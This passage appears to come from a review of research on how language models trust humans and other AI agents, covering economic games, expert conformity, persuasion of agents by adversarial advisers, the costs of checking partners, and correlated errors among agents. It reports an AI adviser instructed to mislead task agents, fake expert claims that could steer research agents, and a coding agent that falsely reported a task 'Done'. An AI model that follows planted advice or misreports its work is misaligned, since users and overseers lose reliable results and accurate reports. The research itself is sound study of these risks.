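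Lerman and Dover also conclude that the models are more biased than people, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only about 200 people answered the loan questions, and their answers varied so much that the formula explained just 4% of the variation, so the study could have missed a real bias in people. The exact amounts also mean little, because the prompt gave no details of the business or how much money it needed.

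Demographic effects were small in the manager and babysitter scenarios but much larger when the model had to hand out money. An auditor who tested a model only with the manager questionnaire would have found almost no bias and might have approved it for use in a bank.

### Saying one thing and betting on another

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared what models state about their trust with what they choose. They wanted to know whether models trained on human writing had picked up people's algorithm aversion. In mid-2024 they tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

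The researchers measured stated trust by asking each of eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how far it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, including flying a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. They repeated this 100 times. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and up to 31 for the larger Llama 3. Five of the eight preferred the expert in all 27 tasks. The gap widened when the prompt said "LLM agent" instead of "algorithm" and narrowed when it said "expert algorithm", but never disappeared.

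Bo and colleagues measured revealed trust using six tasks, such as predicting heart disease or whether an offender would commit another crime. The model saw ten predictions from an expert, ten from an algorithm, and the actual outcome of each case. One source was right nine times out of ten and the other five. The model then had to bet $100 on which source would get the next case right.

The expert had the better record in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better record would have chosen the algorithm half the time. In the tasks about reoffending and students' performance, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. When choosing between two algorithms with arbitrary names, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

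Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the bets. Its coefficients can be converted into the chance that a language model backs the better source in a typical task. The table includes newer language models, which they tested in January 2026.

| Source with the better record | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
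| Algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |
| Human expert | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |

When the expert was better, the smaller models of 2024 bet correctly less often than chance. They had just rated experts above algorithms, so a prior belief that algorithms are better cannot justify these bets. A trustor with that belief could reasonably attribute a score of five out of ten to bad luck, since ten predictions are a small sample.

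Still, the two tests differed in the information they provided as well as in format. The models had no information about performance when they gave ratings, but had a full record when they placed bets. Bo and colleagues copied each test from a different study of people and acknowledge that this makes direct comparison difficult. Poor arithmetic may also explain some of the discrepancy, because a model that can't count the correct predictions in a list has to rely on something else, such as the label.

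The 2026 results fit that explanation. The newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, were much better at finding the stronger source, and their remaining preference for algorithms in the bets was no longer statistically significant. Their trust ratings had also changed. The average gap between experts and algorithms was close to zero, but all six models more often gave the higher rating to the algorithm. They now favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. After only 18 months, the 2024 results had become a poor guide to how current models treat human advice.

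### The word "expert"

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told models who had supposedly answered a question, but not how accurate that source had been in the past. They gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics. The prompt included a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. Bajaj and Tiganj chose the supposed answers at random, so each group was right half the time.

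The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when told in the prompt that nine others had given it, and how often they were wrong without that statement.

| Questions | No one else's answer | Nine other models | Nine experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| General reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Ethics | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

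Friends had about as much influence as other language models. For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure how the sentence changed the probability of each answer. On the reading questions, when nine experts had given a wrong answer, the average shift towards it was large enough to raise its probability from 1% to 97%. The equivalent increase was to 29% for nine other models and 9% for nine friends.

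They call this "harmful conformity", but it isn't obviously a mistake. If nine real specialists agreed on a question in their field, a reader who was right about 90% of the time would often do well to defer to them, and the models could not have known that these specialists were invented. The danger is that anyone can claim to have expert support. A forum member who wrote that nine surgeons recommend an injection might sway a research agent more than one who wrote that nine friends do.

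In another experiment, the models being tested saw opposite answers from one human and one other language model. They seldom changed their own answers. When the human was an expert, they did so on about 7% of the reading questions, and 91% of those changes were to the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, only 40% of the changes were to the friend's answer, and the rest were to the other model's.

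The 2024 models that Bo and colleagues tested also rated experts above algorithms when they had only the labels to go on. The two studies differ once there is a track record, because the models in Bo and colleagues' study then bet on algorithms over experts. The studies also tested different models. In neither study did the models have one general level of trust in people, and they treated a friend very differently from a cardiologist.

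### Expectations that come from training

Some of these preferences must come from the text models are trained on. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on made-up news articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI. All the document sets covered the same 1,625 situations but gave the users different motives. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another, they mostly used it to exploit others. This section calls the models trained on these two sets the optimistic model and the suspicious model.

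The suspicious model scored low on a questionnaire about trust in people. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for every other version. Such a model might treat an honest patient's question about painkillers as an attempt to misuse them. Beliefs shifted even when the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text.

In the trust game, the suspicious model sent less to strangers than the optimistic one. But it sent more than the original model, although the original's higher questionnaire score predicted the opposite. This mismatch did not occur with a second model, OLMo, whose suspicious version sent a stranger $1.10, while the original sent $2.30.

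Kumar and colleagues also asked the models to predict how much they would get back. When the other player was someone who used AI assistants and had a record of ten fair exchanges, both versions of Qwen predicted about $15 in return for $10. Sending money is profitable at that rate, but the suspicious version sent only $3.70, while the optimistic one sent $8.60, so the amount sent evidently depends on more than the return a model predicts.

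The suspicious model sent 8 cents to a player who had kept nearly everything in ten earlier exchanges, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with exactly the same record decided how much to return. Sending the same amount should bring the same financial result in both cases, since the records match and the other participant keeps whatever isn't returned. People can resent a cheat more than bad luck, and Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment rests on that difference. The model's choices fit this distinction, whether or not anything in the model resembles resentment.

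### What "trust" means when a model is the trustor

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) defines trust in these games as voluntary exposure to risk, based on beliefs about the other player, and allows the trustor to be a person or an AI. Language models fit that definition only loosely. The $10 exists only in the prompt, and a model that loses it is no worse off, so Mayer and colleagues would say that the vulnerability that trust requires is missing.

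Most of these researchers are careful not to claim that models have attitudes. Lerman and Dover write of "emulated trust", and Bo and colleagues say that the preferences they measured are in the text that models generate and don't show that the models have preferences of their own. On this reading, "the model trusts experts" means that the model's output follows a claim more often when the prompt attributes it to an expert. A loan applicant or a patient has good reason to care about this pattern even if there is no attitude behind it.

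But such shorthand is useful only if the pattern holds across tasks. If a person says they trust experts and then bets against an expert who performs better, observers can ask what the person really thinks. A model may have no underlying view to find, only one pattern in its ratings and another in its bets. It is therefore safer to report the task along with the result, and to test a model on the decision it will actually make.

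### Whose instructions count

Developers write rules for whose instructions an AI system should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists three kinds of "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, including other AI agents, as information and not as orders.

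OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for that company's models. Its central part, the "chain of command", gives each instruction a level of authority and resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the levels in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and, at the bottom, untrusted text. An instruction on a web page to recommend a certain clinic would count as untrusted text.

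These rules are mainly about authority, while the experiments are mostly about credibility. The person with the bad knee has the authority to tell the agent what to research but may be wrong about the cause of the pain. A clinical trial has no authority over the agent, yet the agent should usually believe it over the user. The lead agent doesn't have to obey a sub-agent's summary either, but it still has to decide whether the summary is true, and it can't do that using a ranking of whose orders come first.

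Experiments sometimes mix deference to experts with deference to the user. In the study by Bajaj and Tiganj, the sentence about nine experts is part of the user's own message. A model that goes along with it may be giving weight to expertise, taking the user's word that the experts exist, or guessing which answer the user wants. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same sentence in the user's message in one condition and on a web page that the model retrieves in another. If the model followed the experts equally in both, the claimed expertise would be what influences it, and anyone who writes a web page could influence it with the same claim.

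## Measuring trust between two AI systems

The lead agent in the knee example relies on another AI system when it accepts a sub-agent's summary without opening the source pages. To study this kind of reliance, some researchers try to make one model trust another and observe what changes. Others give a model decisions with known penalties, calculate how much it should rely on its partner, and count how often it does.

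### Building trust between copies of a model

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, paired each of three models with a copy of itself. They presented the work at a 2026 conference but ran the experiments in July 2025, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. One copy was the trustor and the other the trustee, and the researchers tried three ways to make the trustor trust the trustee:

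- Small talk. The trustee had instructions to build rapport, and the copies sent each other three messages each. Some trustees also had a tactic, such as joking, paying compliments or offering help.
- A script. The trustor received a ready-made conversation as if it had taken part in it. In one script, two friends plan a podcast. In another, they discuss how to beat the last boss in a video game.
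- A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One told the trustor that it trusted the other model "deeply, like a close colleague".

They also combined system prompts with small talk, which made 24 versions in all. None of the versions gave the trustor any real evidence that the trustee was competent or honest.

The researchers then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-item scale that psychologists developed for people in close relationships. It covers dependability, predictability and faith, which is confidence that the partner will remain supportive whatever happens. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) list the items in an earlier version of the paper, and some suit a chatbot badly, such as one about whether the trustee would stay faithful even with no chance of being caught.

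The second measure was a set of 12 money games, each played for $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Several resembled the trust game and three involved a request for a loan, but two were simply requests for the trustor to hand over or share money, so the scores partly reflect generosity.

The third measure was persuasion. The trustor answered 434 yes-or-no questions that have sensible arguments on both sides, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere. It also chose which political figure had done more good in each of 1,225 pairs. For each question, a copy of the model wrote one message arguing for the opposite answer. The researchers reused that message in every condition, so any difference in how often it persuaded the trustor had to come from what the trustor had read beforehand.

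The table averages the published results across the three models and all variants of each method. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, from the score without trust-building.

| Method | Faith | $10 games | $1,000 games | $100,000 games | Persuaded, disputed questions | Persuaded, politicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small talk | +10.5 | +7.0 | −2.9 | −1.4 | +17.1 | +7.8 |
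| Script | +8.8 | +9.0 | +4.5 | −2.6 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| System prompt | +3.3 | +11.1 | +10.0 | +7.8 | +11.9 | +8.5 |
| System prompt and small talk | +10.0 | +8.3 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +21.0 | +11.6 |

Identical arguments changed 58% of the models' answers on disputed questions without any trust-building, and about 79% after a system prompt and small talk meant to build trust. But that combination made the models slightly less willing to risk $100,000.

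### Why the measures disagree

Buyl and colleagues compared the measures by ranking the 24 versions on how much each had raised a given score, then correlating the rankings for each pair of scores. Similar measures gave similar rankings. The two persuasion scores, for example, correlated at 0.88. But the correlations between different types of measure ranged from −0.54 (between faith and investment in the $1,000 games) to 0.13, and 20 of the 21 were negative.

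That negative correlation means that the methods that raised stated faith the most tended to raise investment the least. It doesn't mean that a model which reports more faith invests less. In the table, conversations raised faith a good deal, while system prompts on their own mainly raised investment, which may explain the correlation. With only 24 versions, many of which share prompts, most of the other negative correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. None of these scores can safely be used in place of another.

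The trustor may have stated more faith in the trustee out of politeness, since the trustee itself asks the questions, in the first person, just after a pleasant chat. One question is whether the trustor feels secure because "I will never let you down". Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the other party seems to favor. An easy test would be to have a third party ask the questions.

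Trust also seems unlikely to explain the rise in persuasion. Three of the six scripts portray an established relationship (the podcast, the game and a course of therapy), and the other three read like first meetings. The established relationships raised faith by 12 points on average and persuasion on the disputed questions by 10. The first meetings raised faith by only 6 points but persuasion by 16. If trust made the arguments more persuasive, the established relationships should have raised persuasion more. Perhaps any polite exchange makes a model more likely to go along with the next message. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no neutral or unfriendly conversation of equal length.

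A system prompt that only said "You are talking to another LLM" raised investment by 12.5 points in the $10 games and 11.7 in the $1,000 games, nearly as much as the prompt about deep trust. It raised persuasion by about one point. Buyl and colleagues conclude that models need to be told about a specific relationship before they trust each other, because this prompt had little effect, but that is true only of its effect on persuasion.

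The models are now old, and newer ones may be less swayed by small talk. The single-session design is a more lasting limitation. The trustor had no memory of earlier dealings and never found out whether the trustee had been right or had repaid the money, so the experiment could measure trust gained through conversation but not trust based on the trustee's track record.

### Persuading an agent that has a job to do

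*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks where being persuaded could be clearly wrong. An agent had to find a safe download among real websites, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding scams, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. At every step, it received a suggestion from a second model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

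The six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded about 71% of the time without advice. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice lowered it to about 31%. Models that were better at a task were not reliably harder to mislead. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but the average effect is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the value of following each suggestion, from −1 to 1. For every model, the average rating was positive for good advice and negative for bad advice. The models could evidently distinguish the two on average, yet they often followed bad advice when asked only to choose an action. Some of the people who talked with unreliable advisers behaved similarly. Robinson and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the ratings. A separate program keeps a running estimate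 of how useful the adviser has been, compares it with the agent's own ability, and decides whether the agent should listen. This restored performance under bad advice to roughly its original level and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

The effect of a wrong suggestion also depends on how well the model would do alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models saw a wrong answer that was close to the right one. Seeing such an answer raised a model's accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on questions it almost never got right, but cut it from 76% to 22% on questions it usually got right. The paper therefore treats a source's value as relative to the recipient. A lead agent deciding whether to consult a sub-agent needs to estimate its own competence as well as the sub-agent's.

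Persuading an agent on one topic can also affect its work on unrelated tasks. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) persuaded agents to change their position on a topic such as online privacy, then gave them an unrelated task. In web research, the persuaded agents took 56% longer than the baseline and visited 16% more sites. How easily an agent changed its mind did not predict how much its work changed.

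The models were small. Llama 3.1 8B changed its stated position and kept the new one in 87% of trials when the researchers used no persuasive tactic, but in only 66 to 81% when they used one. This result is a reason to be cautious about persuasion scores in general, because a changed answer can be a sign that the model had no stable answer to begin with.

### Calculating the best decision

The trustors in the small-talk experiment had no evidence about their partners' reliability, so nobody can say how much they should have trusted them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) provides that evidence in 324 scenarios. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The model is told what each option costs, how likely the partner is to succeed and how that likelihood might change. The test measures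 whether the model picks the option with the lowest expected total cost, not whether it trusts its partner in any psychological sense.

The partner is not another AI system. It is a set of probabilities, from which a program draws successes and failures. This makes the exact best decision calculable, by the following rule:

Q(h, a) = expected cost of a now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = the lowest Q(h, a) among the available actions

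Here h is the history so far, a is an action and o is the feedback that might follow. In words, the cost of an action is what it is expected to cost now, plus the average cost of everything afterwards, assuming the best choice at each later step. After the third decision there is nothing left to pay, so one starts at the end and works backwards. Regret is the avoidable part of the cost:

regret = Q(h, a) − V(h)

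In one scenario, a model has three jobs to complete. For each job, it can use a partner and lose 4, 8 or 12 points if the partner fails, or use a backup that always succeeds but deducts 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5 points. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%, so the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The first and third jobs are of the same type, and the second is of another. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at the first type, in which case the partner is equally likely to be good or bad at it.

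Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The probability that the partner is good at such jobs rises to 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.72 = 0.875. Allowing for the software change lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the third job. Delegating that job has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, slightly less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give an expected loss of 5.88, so the model should use the backup.

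The second job tells the model nothing about the third, and delegating it costs 8 × 0.28 = 2.24 on average, less than the backup. The totals for the first decision are therefore

delegate: 4 × 0.28 + 2.24 + (0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5) = 6.63

backup: 1.8 + 2.24 + 3.5 = 7.54

A model that buys the backup for the first job has a regret of 0.91. Of this, 0.68 is the difference between the backup's price and the expected loss. The other 0.23 is the value of what the model would have learned by letting the partner try.

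### When a check is worth its price

Checking a partner is useful only if the result might change what one does next:

value of a check = expected later cost without it − expected later cost with it

If the lead agent will tell the user to see a doctor whatever a sub-agent has found, opening the sub-agent's sources can't improve that advice, so the check has no value for that purpose. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the value of a check normally can't fall below zero for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore a free observation. A check is then a mistake only if the resources it uses outweigh its value.

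In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before starting work. The result would reduce later costs by 0.046 on average, so testing raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, a regret of 0.254 (figures are rounded). Six of the seven models bought the test.

Zhang tested agents in an unusual situation where reading a record could do harm. The agents could read records and then travel back in time to change one event, but they could no longer change anything they had read about. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the record it should have left alone in 56% of episodes, even though it could work out the consequences. When each record carried a reminder that reading it might rule out some changes, this fell to 1%. Gathering information can also rule out options in real settings, such as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample.

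### How the models scored

Chu and Huang counted unnecessary tests in 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, and counted missed tests in 42 scenarios where the best first move was to test.

| Model | Decisions correct | All three decisions correct | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Missed tests (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
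| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect how the models formatted their answers, because an answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong and ended the scenario.

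Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 had no value even before subtracting the fee. In these scenarios, the model could test either of two partners and might later replace one of them, and 107 of the tests were of the partner that would stay. The mistake is understandable because a result about that partner remains relevant, but the result wasn't going to change anything. The mistakes may also add little to the total cost. In the archive scenario, the needless test adds only 2.5%. A count of wrong decisions doesn't show this, and neither does the study's normalised regret, which divides regret by the gap between the best and worst options. If there are only two options, every mistake scores the maximum, however little it costs.

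The same models often passed up information they could have gained through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate cost but gave the model useful information about its partners. For example, a model choosing a shipping route could follow one adviser, at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve the routes of two advisers for 1.837. If it reserved both, it would learn only that at least one had worked. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser was good, and lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 15.

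Seven of these 15 had a matching version in which the model could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, but it never chose the informative option when that option looked like ordinary work. How often a model checks its partners is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns about them.

Chu and Huang also tested whether models responded to a partner's record, using 36 pairs of histories that differed in one respect, such as whether the partner had passed a quality check. Sonnet changed its decision in every pair where it should have and in none where it shouldn't, but both decisions were right in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a success and a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after a success and a fully guaranteed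 one after a failure. A researcher who checked only whether the models responded to the evidence would have marked both as correct.

Models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, the same fee would raise one partner's chance of success by 22.5 percentage points or another's by 15.8. Helping the second partner was better because its part mattered more to the later work: the expected total was 12.4, compared with 14.3 for helping the first (lower is better). Sonnet helped the first partner, whose chance of success would rise more.

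### What happened when the models had the exact probabilities

A model might make a bad decision because it misjudges its partner or because it uses a correct judgement poorly. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner at every step. In the example with three jobs, after the partner succeeded, they would give the model the 0.725 probability that the partner was now good at the first type of job, so the model did not have to calculate this itself.

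Across all seven models, 396 decisions had valid answers both times, and of these, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight and made five new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no mistakes in these scenarios, made one. Qwen improved most, from 12 flawless scenarios to 20, but mainly because more of its answers were in a readable format.

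Chu and Huang conclude that the probabilities fix some errors and introduce others. Their claim about fixing errors is more convincing than their claim about introducing them. They ran each scenario once per condition, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next time, so some of the 28 changes might have occurred without any extra information. Still, the experiment shows that knowing exactly how reliable a partner is doesn't guarantee a good decision about relying on it.

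### When nobody states how reliable the partner is

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can plan well when it knows the rules. But nobody has told the lead agent in the knee example that a sub-agent summarises trials correctly 90% of the time, or how serious a missed side effect would be. A high score under stated rules also doesn't show whether small talk would sway the model, because no published test has measured both in the same models.

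In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent was not told these rates, but it could see both partners' records as they grew. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. A standard algorithm, which gives extra credit to whichever partner it has tried less, did better.

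The better partner is hard to identify. Even after 25 questions each, the worse partner would have the better record about a fifth of the time, and using it throughout would mean only five fewer correct answers out of 30. The models' mistake was settling on a partner so early, before the records were very informative. Telling them to balance trying partners out against using the better one did not reliably fix this, and in larger experiments it often worked less well than choosing partners at random.

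Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, let agents gain experience over several games and measured trust by how much they paid to check each other. Four agents each know the answer to one puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to escape. On each turn, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. The right password frees everyone, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is a scripted partner whose errors the researcher controls.

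Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows checks per game for the version without memory and for the normal version when the scripted partner was always right. The last column shows the average number of coins the normal version kept with this partner.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with memory | Change | Coins kept |
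| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 3.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 0.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking and did very badly. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. But GPT-5.4 mini, which formed little trust by this measure, kept more coins than either Claude model because it had never checked much. Chen's warning against compulsory checking is sound where delay is dangerous, as in this game, but it would apply less to a task where the team could take its time.

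The fall in checking also reflects more than trust in the scripted partner, because nearly all of the drop was in GPT-5.1's checks of its own copies. Without memory, the model aimed only 7% of its checks at the scripted partner (about 0.20 per game), compared with 14% with memory (about 0.06 per game).

Responses to failure are more clearly directed at one partner. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, whereas the Claude models checked the whole team about as much as they would have after a clean record, or more. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed when two failures came in a row, but only 24% when they came four games apart, which suggests that it responded to the timing of failures as well as their number. The comparisons between models are tentative because most conditions had only five to ten runs.

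Work with real tools gives further reason for caution. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examines when models use a web search to answer factual questions. Searching helped on average, but four of seven models made redundant calls and did worse as a result, so needless checking also occurs outside invented scenarios. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), lead agents acted on a risky sub-agent's response in 72% of the cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half.

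That is far from 99% correct decisions, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A model that buys worthless checks when it knows their exact price is unlikely to do better when it has to guess, so a low score under stated rules is a bad sign for messier work. A high score is weaker evidence about such work because the test leaves out the hardest part of the real job.

Chu and Huang's scenarios also leave out dishonest or mistaken reports, so whenever the program announces that the partner's job succeeded, it did. In practice, a later agent often has only the earlier agent's account of its work, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that false claims are common in such accounts. In one case, a coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the result to the wrong branch, so the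 change the user had asked for never arrived. An agent that updated its trust from that report would have counted the job as a success.

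## How reliance and error spread among many AI agents

When many agents work together, a later agent can build on an earlier agent's mistake, and several agents can make the same mistake at once and appear to confirm each other. The knee report could have both problems, because it passes through a series of steps and its sub-agents usually run on the same or similar models.

### Errors along a chain

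Suppose the report takes five steps. A sub-agent searches, chooses pages and summarises them, then the lead agent merges the summaries and a citation agent adds links. Each step goes right 95% of the time, nobody checks anything, and errors at different steps are independent. The report is right only if every step is:

0.95⁵ = 0.77

Nearly one report in four therefore contains an error, although each step fails only one time in twenty.

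Assuming independence makes the estimate somewhat pessimistic. The share of correct reports would be 95% if all five steps failed on exactly the same questions, and 75% if no two steps ever failed on the same question. The assumption that no step repairs an earlier one matters more. If each step after the first corrected half of the errors it received and added new ones at the same rate as before, about 91% of reports would be right.

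Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, looked for such repairs in 500 chains of language models across ten subjects. They split each answer into separate claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In chains of three models, the average score improved from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last, but factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. Perhaps the later models removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some true ones in the process.

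Later models in these chains had a good chance to spot mistakes, since each saw the original question and every earlier answer, but the lead agent in the knee example sees only summaries of pages it has not opened. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread when agents treat each other's outputs as premises, count repetition as support, and store unchecked claims for later use. An agent that treats a claim as a premise has little reason to look for a mistake in it.

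### How much agreement is worth

A developer might try to catch errors by giving several agents the same question and taking the majority answer. This works well if the agents make different mistakes. If each of n agents has errors with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent agents would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative:

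effective number of agents = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent agents. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is two, however many agents are added.

Correlated errors also make a unanimous answer much weaker evidence. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options. If they err independently, all five are right on 33% of questions and all five are wrong on only 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose instead that all five give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. All five are then right on 56% of questions and wrong on 10%, so a unanimous answer is right only 85% of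 the time, five percentage points more often than a single agent's answer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models. Two further sets of questions gave similar results.

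| Questions | Effective number of models | Majority of nine right | Best single model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the nine models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the questions in the first set. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of those questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

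The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the majority, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best. Qwen3-32B came first on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

But models also share mistakes on questions with clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

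*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. According to Kohli's summary, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

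More accurate models also tended to have more of their errors in common. Replacing weak agents with strong ones may therefore reduce errors overall, but the remaining errors will be harder to catch by comparing the agents' answers.

Confidence may not identify these shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were fairly confident in the wrong answers they shared. That comparison covered only 12 shared errors, and the rate at which the models matched was not statistically significant.

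Copies of a single model can be even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The shared name did no harm, but three sub-agents this similar could easily choose the same misleading page about knees.

### When models see each other's answers

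Agents can also come to share errors by reading each other's answers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS to measure this. It has 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and each one involves three steps:

1. The model answers alone, and the researchers estimate its confidence.
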